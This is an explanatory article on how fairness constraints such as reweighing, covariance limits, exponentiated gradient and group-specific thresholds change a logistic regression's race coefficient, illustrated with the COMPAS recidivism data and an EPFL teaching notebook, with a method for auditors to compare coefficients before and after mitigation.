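# How to tell from a model's coefficients whether a group-fair classifier still relies on race

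## What a group-fair classifier is, and what it means for it to rely on race

A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns one of two answers, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it". Banks, employers and courts use classifiers that software has fitted to records of past cases, and in many of those records the outcomes differ by race. Race is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts its use in decisions. The usual symbol for it is A, with A = 1 for one group and A = 0 for the other. A group-fair classifier makes some chosen statistic equal across the groups, such as the selection rate or the error rate.

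This kind of parity is measured on group totals, so a classifier can satisfy it while adding points to the scores of people of one race. In some models, this is hard to detect. But in a logistic regression, one of the oldest and most common kinds of classifier, the rule is a short list of weights that an auditor can read.

### The COMPAS data

Much of the research on this problem uses one set of court records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the newsroom obtained the scores of 18,610 people rated in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial, and matched them to later arrest records. Analysts usually drop ordinary traffic cases and people whose COMPAS screening fell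 more than 30 days from their arrest. Keeping only Black and white defendants then leaves 5,278 people, 3,175 Black and 2,103 white. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course chapter, reports that 52.3% of the Black defendants and 39.1% of the white defendants were re-arrested within two years. In the COMPAS examples, A = 1 means Black and A = 0 means white.

These data record re-arrests, not offenses. They count someone who commits a crime undetected as a success and someone the police arrest without good cause as a failure. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents' re-arrest rate rises even if their behavior doesn't change. Bergeron and Hardebolle (2025), in *Fairness Week 2*, a teaching notebook from the Swiss university EPFL, treat this as measurement bias, because nobody has data on crimes themselves and the models are trained on arrests instead.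 The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a difference in recorded arrests, and these data cannot show how much of it reflects conduct.

The re-arrest rates are also too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept people screened after April 1, 2014 if they were re-arrested, but had dropped those who were not, because two years had not yet passed for them. In the larger file of 7,214 people, from which analysts draw the 5,278, correcting this lowers the re-arrest rate from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The difference between the groups hardly changes, and COMPAS's false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people who were not re-arrested. The data are therefore still fairly reliable for comparing the groups, but less so for estimating how often each group is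 re-arrested.

### Logistic regression and its coefficients

A logistic regression first computes a weighted sum of the inputs, the score:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is an input, such as age or the number of prior offenses, and each b is a weight, or coefficient, that the software chose to fit the past cases. The constant b₀ is the score of a person whose inputs are all zero. A second step turns the score into a probability p between 0 and 1:

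p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Solving this formula for the score gives score = ln(p / (1 − p)). The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, so the score is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 and a score of 0. The classifier then compares the probability with a threshold to produce an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, it returns "yes" exactly when the score is above zero.

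A coefficient b is how much the score changes when its input increases by one unit and every other input stays fixed. This increase multiplies the odds by e^b, which is called the odds ratio. The race coefficient is the coefficient of a race indicator, an input that is either 0 or 1, and it compares one group with a stated reference group.

ProPublica's analysis provides a real example of a race coefficient, from a logistic regression predicting whether COMPAS would rate a defendant medium or high risk instead of low. The regression describes COMPAS's ratings, not its internal formula, which is proprietary. The coefficient for Black defendants, relative to white defendants, was 0.477, and e^0.477 is about 1.61. A Black defendant's odds of a higher rating were thus about 61% greater than those of a white defendant with the same sex, age band, charge level, number of priors and later re-arrest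 record. Each prior offense had a coefficient of 0.269, so being Black was associated with the same increase in log-odds as about 1.8 extra priors.

ProPublica reported this result as "45 percent more likely", which is consistent with an odds ratio of 1.61. A white man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no later re-arrest has a score equal to the constant, −1.526, which gives a probability of 17.9%. For a Black man with the same record, the score is −1.049 and the probability is 25.9%, or 1.45 times as high. If both men had five priors, their probabilities would be 45.5% and 57.3%, a ratio of only 1.26. The odds ratio is 1.61 in both comparisons. A coefficient fixes the change in odds, but the change in probability also depends on the starting probability, so it would be a mistake for an auditor to report "61% more likely".

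### Parity criteria and mitigation

Write Y for what actually happened, Ŷ for the classifier's answer, and P for a probability, with the condition after the bar. Demographic parity requires equal rates of "yes" in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

COMPAS fails it by a wide margin. If a rating of 5 or more counts as "high risk", COMPAS flags 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of white defendants by Stanford's calculation, a gap in selection rates of 24.5 percentage points.

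The selection-rate ratio puts the same two rates into a fraction, the lower over the higher:

ratio = (lower selection rate) / (higher selection rate)

American employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a benchmark for the ratio between groups' selection rates. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones that contain this rule. The Labor Department's parallel copy of the rule was still in the federal code on June 16, 2026, according to the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

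The ratio depends on which outcome counts as selection, and that choice can determine whether a tool passes. For COMPAS, the ratio of flagging rates is 0.57 and the ratio of low-risk rates is 0.63, so both fall short of 0.8. But if a tool flags 10% of one group and 5% of the other, the ratio of flagging rates is 0.5, which fails, while the ratio of clearing rates is 90/95, or 0.95, which passes. The federal rule concerns selection for a job, which is the good outcome.

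Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed, takes the true outcome into account:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The formula equates the groups' true positive rates when y = 1 and their false positive rates when y = 0. COMPAS equalizes neither. Among defendants who were later re-arrested, it flagged 71.5% of Black defendants and 50.4% of white defendants. Among those who were not re-arrested, it flagged 42.3% and 22.0%, respectively. Hardt and his co-authors wanted to replace demographic parity because it lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the lender accepts the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group.

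The two criteria generally conflict. A classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups meets equalized odds, but at the COMPAS re-arrest rates it would flag 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.523 = 50.9% of Black defendants and 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.391 = 45.6% of white defendants. When re-arrest rates differ, a classifier that meets equalized odds can have equal selection rates only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which makes it no better than chance. Calling a classifier "group-fair" is therefore ambiguous without naming the criterion it meets.

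Mitigation is any change that brings a model closer to the chosen parity, and the condition it imposes is called a parity constraint. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes methods by the stage at which they act. Some alter the training data before the model is fitted. Others build the constraint into training, so that the software searches for an accurate model among those that satisfy it. Others leave the fitted model alone and change the decision rule, such as by setting a separate threshold for each group.

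### Output gaps, direct use and proxy use

People who say that a classifier "discriminates by race" may mean that its average output differs between racial groups, that it uses recorded race, or that it uses something that stands in for race. Evidence for one of these properties is often poor evidence for another.

An output gap is a difference between groups in average score or selection rate. COMPAS has an output gap of 24.5 points, but that figure alone is not enough to tell which inputs produced the gap.

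Direct use of race means that changing the recorded race, with every other input held fixed, changes the decision. The regression fitted to COMPAS ratings would use race directly if a court used it as a classifier. At five priors, the white man in the example scores −0.181 and the Black man scores 0.296. Their scores fall on opposite sides of zero, although race is the only input that differs between them.

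Proxy use means that the decision depends on a feature, or a combination of features, that is associated with race and influences the output. Stanford's chapter illustrates this with a small simulation. The true outcome depends on ability to repay and slightly on group membership, and a third variable, which stands in for ZIP code in a segregated city, is associated with both repayment ability and group. A model with all three inputs predicts average probabilities that differ by 10.5 points between the two groups. A race-blind model, meaning one that does not receive race when it predicts, has a gap of 14.7 points when its only input is the ZIP-code variable. The second model lost the repayment variable as well as race, so removing race does not explain all of the increase. The simulation still shows that a model without race as an input can have a large racial gap.

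Proxy use requires more than an association with race. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that lends in one mostly white ZIP code and one mostly Black one. ZIP code predicts race in that city, but the bank only considers whether an applicant lives in either of those two areas, which is unrelated to race. The paper contrasts this with a bank that uses ZIP code to pick out white applicants, then hides the pattern by also making offers to people who show little interest in a loan and would probably decline. Offers no longer differ by race, but the bank still sorts applicants by a stand-in for it. The test for proxy use therefore applies to the quantity that drives the decision, which may be a combination of inputs rather than a single column in the data.

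Researchers disagree about how strongly a feature must be associated with race to count as a proxy. Datta and colleagues start from a definition that requires race and the proxy to predict each other perfectly, but concede that this is too strict for practice. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys the existing definitions and concludes that there is no single clear one, only a cluster of related concerns. In the COMPAS data, Bergeron and Hardebolle report that the number of prior offenses has a correlation of 0.22 with being Black and 0.29 with re-arrest, so under the broad definition used above, nearly any useful model of re-arrest will involve some proxy use. Finding proxy use does not settle whether the feature is justified.

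### How equal rates can hide direct use

An example with four loan applicants is enough to show the difference between using race directly and producing different outcomes by race. A lender computes the score x + A − 2.5, where x is savings in thousands of dollars and A encodes race, and lends when the score is above zero. The coefficient on race is 1, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.7.

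| Applicant | A | Savings x | Years in job w | Score x + A − 2.5 | Decision | Decision with A switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | lend | lend |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | refuse | lend |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | lend | refuse |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | refuse | refuse |

The lender accepts one of the two applicants in each group, so demographic parity holds exactly and the selection-rate ratio is 1. Yet it accepts applicant 3 and rejects applicant 2, who has the same savings, and switching only the recorded race changes two of the four decisions. The classifier can also satisfy equalized odds while relying on race this way. If applicants 1 and 3 go on to repay and the other two would have defaulted, the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

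A second lender ignores both race and savings and uses the score w − 2.5, where w is years in the current job. It makes the same four decisions as the first lender. The parity figures depend only on race, decision and repayment, so they are identical for the two lenders.

This holds beyond small tables. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the true outcome, the protected attribute and the prediction or score, and they prove that no such criterion can distinguish certain very different models. In one of their two scenarios, the best score that satisfies equalized odds is a single feature, such as a driving record, with no adjustment for race. In the other, the best such score combines a feature like income with a negative weight on race. They choose the numbers so that outcome, race and score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so every parity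 test gives the same result for the score that uses race and the score that does not.

They also warn that going beyond such tests requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular features. The warning is fair for questions such as whether income is a legitimate factor. It applies less to whether a formula contains a term for race and how large that term is, because anyone with access to the weights can check both.

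## Why a parity constraint puts weight on race

In the four-applicant example, the first lender reached equal rates by using race. Savings averaged 2.5 in group 0 and 1.5 in group 1, and the extra point for A = 1 exactly offset the difference. A parity constraint produces this kind of adjustment when race is an input and the other inputs differ by race. The size of the adjustment follows from a little algebra.

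### The compensation formula

Take a logistic regression with one input besides race:

score = βx + γA + b

Here β is the weight on x, γ is the race coefficient and b is the constant. Write m₀ and m₁ for the average of x in each group. The average score is βm₀ + b in group 0 and βm₁ + γ + b in group 1, so the group gap in average score is β(m₁ − m₀) + γ. The gap is zero only when

γ = −β(m₁ − m₀)

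The race coefficient has to cancel the difference that x introduces. With several inputs, the right-hand side is a sum of such terms, one per input. For the lender, β is 1 and m₁ − m₀ is −1, so γ = 1.

Now suppose we add a parity constraint to an existing model. Let x be normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. Before mitigation, β = 1, γ = 0.1 and b = 0. The gap in average score is 0.6, of which 0.5 comes from x and 0.1 from race. If β stays at 1, parity requires γ = −0.5. This lowers every score in group 1 by 0.6, so the two score distributions coincide. At the usual probability threshold of 0.5, the selection rate for group 1 falls from 72.6% to 50%, while the rate for group 0 stays at 50%.

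The parity constraint increases the difference in predictions between people who are alike except for race. Before mitigation, a person with x = 0 had a probability of 0.50 in group 0 and 0.52 in group 1. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.38. Switching only the recorded race would have changed the decision for about 4% of people under the old model. Under the new model, it changes the decision for the 19% of people whose x lies between 0 and 0.5.

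Parity increases direct use of race only if β(m₁ − m₀) is larger in magnitude than the original race coefficient γ, because the constraint sets that coefficient to −β(m₁ − m₀) whatever its original value. If past discrimination had given the model a γ of 2, the same constraint would have changed it to −0.5, reducing direct use. If the inputs do not differ by race, m₁ − m₀ is zero, so parity sets γ to zero and removes direct use. The inputs do differ in the COMPAS data, where Black defendants have more recorded priors on average.

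### Group thresholds are a race coefficient in another form

An analyst can also leave the model alone and give each group its own threshold. Call the probability thresholds t₀ and t₁, and write logit(t) for the log-odds of t. A person in group 0 gets a "yes" when βx + b exceeds logit(t₀), and a person in group 1 when βx + γ + b exceeds logit(t₁). A model with a single threshold of 0.5 makes exactly the same decisions if its constant is b − logit(t₀) and its race coefficient is

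γ′ = γ + logit(t₀) − logit(t₁)

If the thresholds in the example are 0.5 for group 0 and 0.646 for group 1, their log-odds are 0 and 0.6, so γ′ = 0.1 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.5. Every person gets the same decision as under the model whose race coefficient moved from 0.1 to −0.5. Moving race from the formula into the thresholds therefore doesn't change who gets a "yes".

### Why the most accurate rule under parity uses race

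Changing γ can close a gap in scores, and so can shrinking β to zero. But with β at zero, the model gives everyone the same score and no longer uses x. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) proves that group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to equalize selection rates.

Let p be a person's probability of a true "yes", given all the inputs including race. Selecting this person is correct with probability p, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − p, so selecting them instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1. A rule's expected accuracy therefore depends only on the sum of 2p − 1 over the people it selects. If the share selected from each group is fixed, that sum is largest when the places in each group go to the members with the highest p, which a cut-off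 on p in each group achieves. Any other rule with the same selection rates passes over someone for a member of the same group with a lower p, which reduces the sum.

This argument holds even when the two selection rates differ, so it covers looser constraints, such as a minimum selection-rate ratio of 0.8. It also implies that a model without access to race can do no better than separate thresholds at the same selection rates, and the paper's experiments with sex-blind models fit that prediction. The argument does not establish whether the law allows separate thresholds.

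The theorem extends a result on pretrial detention by Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They weigh the violent crimes that detention prevents against the cost of detaining people and reach the same kind of rule, which is to detain the riskiest share of each racial group. Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to race-specific thresholds, but with different values. Without any constraint, the best rule applies one threshold to everybody, which they regard as an important kind of equality in itself. When the constrained and unconstrained rules differ, parity between groups requires holding individuals of different races to different standards.

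Researchers have also worked out where the thresholds should lie. For demographic parity, *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives them as

t₀ = 1/2 − k / (2 × share of group 0)

t₁ = 1/2 + k / (2 × share of group 1)

where k is whatever number closes the gap. The smaller group's threshold moves further from 0.5, because each decision in a small group has a larger effect on that group's selection rate. In the example, with groups of equal size, the thresholds are about 0.426 and 0.574, and the rule selects 61.8% of each group.

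These thresholds again imply a race coefficient of −0.5, since 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.5, but the constant is 0.3 instead of 0. If the original model's probabilities are correct, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.646 lower accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points, while 0.426 and 0.574 lower it by only about 0.8. The race coefficient measures how far apart the two groups' standards are but doesn't show whether one group's standard rose or the other's fell, so an auditor has to read it together with the constant.

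The theorem has limits in practice because it assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities and that people's probabilities do not bunch at a few values. COMPAS ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so there may be no pair of cut-offs that gives exactly equal rates. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proves that the best rule in a broader setting still uses a threshold for each group, but may need to decide at random for people exactly on a threshold. Also, accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcome, which in the COMPAS data is re-arrest.

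Even so, the theorem explains why we should expect constrained training to put weight on race, and that weight need not be a sign of a programming error. A logistic regression with race as an input can reproduce any pair of group thresholds through γ and b, so software that looks for an accurate model under parity will tend to find these thresholds.

### What each method leaves in the weights

Mitigation methods differ in how close they come to this solution and in where evidence of reliance on race appears. The table shows the results of applying the main methods to the two-group example, assuming groups of equal size and outcomes that follow the original model. The third column expresses any separate thresholds as a race coefficient.

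| Method | γ in the fitted model | γ implied by the decisions | Selected in group 0 | Selected in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| Reweighing | −0.40 | −0.40 | 59.7% | 63.6% |
| Covariance constraint of zero | −0.49 | −0.49 | about 62% | about 62% |
| Exponentiated gradient | one value per model | no single value | nearly equal | nearly equal |
| Best group thresholds | 0.1 | −0.5 | 61.8% | 61.8% |

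### Reweighing

Reweighing changes how much each training case counts without changing its recorded outcome. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) weight each case by the share of cases that would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually has it. In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women succeed. A successful woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 and an unsuccessful woman 0.67, while a successful man gets 0.75 and an unsuccessful man 2. The weighted success rate is then 60% for both sexes.

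The effect on a logistic regression that includes race is simple. As Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, point out, the weights shift every score in a group by the same amount:

shift for group a = logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | A = a)

Subtracting group 0's shift from group 1's gives the change in the race coefficient, and the overall rate cancels:

change in γ = logit P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − logit P(Y = 1 | A = 1)

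Reweighing subtracts the whole difference between the groups' log-odds of the recorded outcome from the race coefficient, γ, and leaves β, the coefficient on x, unchanged. It does this even though part of the difference arises because x predicts the outcome and differs by race. A race coefficient that starts near zero therefore tends to turn negative for the group with the higher outcome rate. In the two-group example, the outcome rates are 50% and 62.2%, their log-odds differ by 0.50, and γ falls from 0.1 to −0.40.

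An auditor can calculate this change before seeing any fitted weights. The COMPAS re-arrest rates of 52.3% and 39.1% have log-odds of 0.09 and −0.44, so reweighing should lower the coefficient on being Black by about 0.54, whatever other inputs the model contains. This result holds in large samples for an unpenalized logistic regression of the correct form, so a real model may differ somewhat.

Reweighing does not guarantee parity. In the example, it reduces the gap in selection rates from 22.6 points to 3.9. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, with 3,000 runs per condition, it reduced the gap only from 4.1 points to 2.1 when the group of interest had the higher outcome rate. The other inputs in the simulations do not differ between the groups, so parity would require a race coefficient of zero. The true coefficient is 0.7, but the outcome rates of 13.5% and 10.0% differ by only 0.34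 in log-odds, so by the formula, reweighing leaves γ at about 0.36. The difference in log-odds is smaller than the true coefficient because most of the simulated people have probabilities close to 0 or 1, where a change in log-odds hardly alters the probability.

The same simulations show that γ alone is a poor guide to how much the constraint harms each group. The race coefficient changed by −0.34 in both cases, but the higher-rate group's scores fell by 0.16 when it was half the population and by 0.26 when it was a fifth. For the minority group, the share of true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, while overall accuracy barely changed. The labels in these simulations were accurate. If the records had undercounted one group's cases, the same shift might have corrected an error.

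Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, explain that balanced training data are not enough because the model's output can still vary with race if its inputs do. They derive weights that do satisfy the parity constraint, multiplying each group's positive cases by 1 − t and its negative cases by t, where t is that group's best threshold. The group's scores then shift by −logit(t), so the race coefficient changes by logit(t₀) − logit(t₁), as it does with separate thresholds. In their analysis, resampling the data, changing the costs of errors during training and moving the thresholds afterwards can all lead to the same rule.

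Kamiran and Calders wanted race to be used only in training, and they rejected group-specific cut-offs because such rules "heavily use" the protected attribute. But an analyst who reweights the data and leaves race among the inputs gets an approximate version of those cut-offs.

### The covariance constraint

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, build parity into training. Selection rates are hard to optimize because they jump whenever a person crosses the threshold, so the method instead constrains the covariance between the protected attribute and the score, which changes more smoothly. Training finds the weights that best fit the data while keeping this covariance between −c and c, for a value of c chosen by the analyst.

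When A is 0 or 1 and a share q of people belongs to group 1, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the gap in average score. Setting c to zero therefore requires equal average scores, and if race is an input, the weights must satisfy the compensation formula exactly. The software may also change β, but in the two-group example β falls only to about 0.98 and γ ends at about −0.49, because adjusting the weight on race reduces accuracy less than giving up information in x. A looser constraint changes γ less. Without a constraint, the covariance in the example is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. A limit of 0.05 permits a score gap of 0.2, which puts γ near −0.3.

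Zafar and colleagues exclude the protected attribute from the inputs, so their model has no race coefficient. The weights on the other features have to offset one another instead, which spreads the compensation across proxies. An analyst who applies the constraint to a model with a race input will usually find most of the compensation in γ, the race coefficient.

Equal average scores also do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same average, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. A threshold one point above the average selects 15.9% of the first group and 30.9% of the second. On the two datasets that Zafar and colleagues tested, lower covariance went with more equal selection rates, but they acknowledge that they observed this link only empirically. An auditor may therefore find that a model fails demographic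 parity even though its race coefficient exactly cancels the gap in average scores.

### Exponentiated gradient

Exponentiated gradient, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, works like a repeated game. One player proposes a classifier, and the other raises the penalty on whichever parity condition the classifiers so far have violated. The first player then fits a new classifier under the updated penalties, and the rounds continue until neither player could gain much by changing strategy.

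For demographic parity, the penalty adds d to the loss for every "yes" to a member of a given group, with d positive for one group and negative for the other. A wrong decision has a loss of 1, so a "yes" has an expected loss of 1 − p + d and a "no" has an expected loss of p. The "yes" has the lower expected loss when p exceeds (1 + d)/2, so the penalty again amounts to a separate threshold for each group. In the two-group example, penalties of 0.149 for group 1 and −0.149 for group 0 reproduce the thresholds of 0.574 and 0.426. If the classifier is a logistic regression with race as an input, as in some of the paper's experiments, each round moves its race coefficient accordingly.

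The final classifier, however, is a collection of models, each with a probability. It draws one at random for each prediction, so no single set of weights describes it, and averaging the coefficients can mislead. For example, an even mixture of two models with β = 1 and b = 0 might have γ = 0.1 in the first and γ = −1.1 in the second. The first selects 72.6% of group 1 and the second 27.4%, which averages to 50%, the same as for group 0. The average race coefficient is −0.5. A model with that coefficient would always select a member of group 1 with x = 0.8, but the mixture selects this person only half the time, while it always selects a member of group 0 with the same x.

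An auditor of such a system needs each model's weights and its probability of being drawn. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a simpler version, a grid search, that tries a range of penalties and keeps one model, so there is only one race coefficient to read. The grid search performed very close to the mixture on new data, although it sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data.

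### Post-processing

With post-processing, the fitted weights can look the same before and after mitigation. In the last row of the table, the model file contains a race coefficient of 0.1, but the system decides as if it were −0.5. Of the methods that Agarwal and colleagues compared, only post-processing requires a person's race at prediction time. An auditor should therefore ask for the complete decision rule, including any thresholds, and use the formula above to convert the thresholds into a race coefficient.

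Keeping the adjustment outside the model preserves the model's probability estimates. If the original model was accurate, a member of group 1 with x = 0 has a 52% chance of a positive outcome, and a system with separate thresholds can still report that figure. A model with γ = −0.5 reports 38%, which is no longer an accurate estimate of this person's chances. Lipton and colleagues make a similar objection to training methods that use the protected attribute but withhold it from the final model. They argue that these methods distort the predicted probabilities, so it becomes unclear what the output means.

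Some post-processing methods adjust the whole range of scores. Optimal transport, for example, moves each group's score distribution onto a common one with as little total movement as possible. If the two groups' distributions have the same shape and spread, every score in a group moves by the same amount, which is equivalent to changing γ and the constant. If the spreads differ, the method also stretches or compresses the scores, so the effect of race depends on where a person stands in the distribution and no single coefficient can express it.

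Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, note that most such transport methods depend explicitly on the protected attribute, and propose one that does not. Their method computes a correction from the other inputs alone and subtracts it from the original score. Race data help to choose the size of the correction, but the finished model never receives a person's race. If the original model did not use race either, the finished model's race coefficient is zero by construction, and the model can rely on race only through the remaining features.

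## Comparing the race coefficient before and after mitigation

An auditor can check whether a parity constraint has put weight on race by fitting the same logistic regression with and without the constraint and comparing the race coefficients. This requires access to the training data and race as an input. The two models should also code race and scale their inputs the same way, because a difference in either can change a coefficient without changing any decision.

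### Fitting the model twice

1. Fix the coding of race. With two groups, use a single column that is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. With more groups, choose a reference group and give every other group its own column. Both models need the same reference group.
2. Fix the scaling. If the software divides inputs by their standard deviations, calculate these once from the original data and use them in both models. Otherwise a weight can change only because its unit did.
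3. Fit both models to the same people, with the same inputs and the same penalty on large weights, so that only the mitigation differs. *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (2019) follows a similar design. It compares several fair methods with an unconstrained logistic regression and runs one of them at three levels of strictness. Several levels are better than one, because the race coefficient can pass through zero as the constraint tightens.
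4. List every weight in both models, including the constant, and convert any group thresholds into a race coefficient.
5. Put an interval around the change with a bootstrap. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and repeat the whole procedure on it, including the calculation of any case weights. Record the difference between the two race coefficients. After a thousand or so draws, the middle 95% of these differences is the interval. Both models must use the same draw, because their sampling errors are correlated and partly cancel in the difference.
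6. Convert the coefficients into probabilities for a few typical people.

For the two-group example and reweighing, the resulting table is short:

| | Before | After reweighing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Weight on x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Race coefficient | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Probability at x = 0, group 0 | 50.0% | 56.1% | +6.1 points |
| Probability at x = 0, group 1 | 52.5% | 46.2% | −6.3 points |

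Before mitigation, a person in group 1 was 2.5 points above an otherwise identical person in group 0, and afterwards they were 9.9 points below.

### The COMPAS notebook

The teaching notebook by Bergeron and Hardebolle is a good real case to try this on. It uses the records of 6,172 Broward County defendants of all races, 5,246 to train a logistic regression for re-arrest and 926 to test it. The largest weights are 0.85 per standard deviation of prior offenses, 0.77 for being under 25 and −0.74 for being over 45. The weights on race are smaller: 0.173 for African-American, 0.056 for Caucasian, −0.008 for Asian, −0.012 for Native American, −0.151 for Other and −0.177 for Hispanic.

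This model has no reference group, because each of the six races has its own column. Adding 1 to all six weights and subtracting 1 from the constant would leave every score unchanged, so only the differences between the weights are meaningful. The difference between African-American and Caucasian is 0.117, an odds ratio of about 1.12. One extra prior offense adds 0.179 on the original scale, so being Black rather than white adds as much to the score as about two-thirds of a prior. In ProPublica's regression on the COMPAS ratings, the corresponding figure was 1.8 priors.

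Bergeron and Hardebolle take the weight of 0.17 as a sign that the model is racially biased, but this is weak evidence for the comparison with white defendants. The notebook gives no interval, but the training set has 2,713 Black and 1,783 white defendants, so the standard error of the difference is at least 0.06. A 95% interval would be at least as wide as 0.00 to 0.24, so the model may have made almost no direct use of race before mitigation.

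Even so, it flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white defendants. The notebook tries several remedies, with these results:

| Version | Race columns among the inputs | Black defendants flagged | White defendants flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | six | 60.0% | 30.3% | 65.8% |
| Race removed | none | 57.4% | 30.3% | 67.2% |
| Four selected inputs | none | 60.2% | 46.3% | 60.7% |
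| Transformed data | five, altered | 40.5% | 41.9% | 63.5% |
| Reweighing | five | 49.6% | 43.1% | 65.7% |
| Exponentiated gradient | six | 45.7% | 45.3% | 65.5% |

Removing race reduces the gap only from 29.6 points to 27.1, so most of the gap comes from the other inputs, mainly priors and age. The compensation formula therefore implies that parity needs a race coefficient with the opposite sign and a magnitude much larger than 0.117. The two methods that came close to parity with almost no loss of accuracy, reweighing and exponentiated gradient, both had information about race among their inputs.

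The test set is too small to rank these two methods. It contains 462 Black and 320 white defendants, so the gap in flagging rates has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the true gap after reweighing, measured at 6.4 points, could be zero. The accuracy figures are not fully comparable either, because the 65.5% for exponentiated gradient matches 4,042 correct predictions among all 6,172 defendants, while the other figures match whole numbers of correct predictions among the 926 test defendants.

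Comparing weights would make little sense for two of the versions. The one with four inputs is a different model. In the other, the transformed data replace every input with a new number meant to hide group membership, so the columns no longer have their original meanings.

### The missing weights and the leftover race columns

The notebook prints no weights after mitigation. Students see that the flagging rates have converged, but not what happened to the race coefficients.

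The reweighing step also has a coding problem. To identify the protected attribute for the software, the code moves the African-American column out of the inputs and into the row labels. As far as the printed code shows, the other five race columns stay in the inputs. Anyone with a zero in all five must be Black, so the model can still recover that information, with Black defendants as the reference group. An auditor who searched the fitted model for a weight called "African-American" would find none and might conclude that the model is race-blind.

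The missing weights can be estimated from the case weights, which the notebook does print. Black defendants count 0.869 each if they were re-arrested and 1.165 if they were not. For everyone else, the figures are 1.193 and 0.868. Reweighing adds the logarithm of the ratio of these two numbers to each group's scores:

Black defendants: ln(0.869 / 1.165) = −0.29

Everyone else: ln(1.193 / 0.868) = +0.32

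The difference between Black and white defendants should therefore fall by 0.61, from 0.117 to about −0.49. In the model as coded, this would appear as a weight of about +0.49 on the Caucasian column. The sampling error of the change is about 0.06, which gives an interval of −0.72 to −0.50. So it is unclear whether the original model used race against Black defendants, but very likely that the reweighted one uses race in their favor. (The 0.61 is larger than the 0.54 calculated earlier from the two-year re-arrest rates because the notebook uses a different re-arrest column and compares Black defendants with everyone else.)

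If the original model gives a white defendant a 50% chance of re-arrest, it gives a Black defendant with the same record a 53% chance. After reweighing, the expected figures are 58% for the white defendant and 46% for the Black defendant. These estimates assume a large sample and an unpenalized model, but the flagging rates in the notebook moved in the same directions, up for white defendants and down for Black defendants.

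Exponentiated gradient narrowed the gap further, so its models probably put even more weight on race. If the gap keeps shrinking at the same rate per unit of race coefficient, closing it completely would take a coefficient of roughly −0.65. This is a crude extrapolation, and confirming it would require the weights of each model in the mixture.

This exercise would be better if it kept only Black and white defendants, used one race column and printed all the weights for every method. To make the model race-blind, the code has to remove all six race columns.

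### Published comparisons

A literature search found no published table comparing a logistic regression's race coefficient on real data before and after adding a parity constraint. It did find plots and partial printouts, as well as software that could produce such a table.

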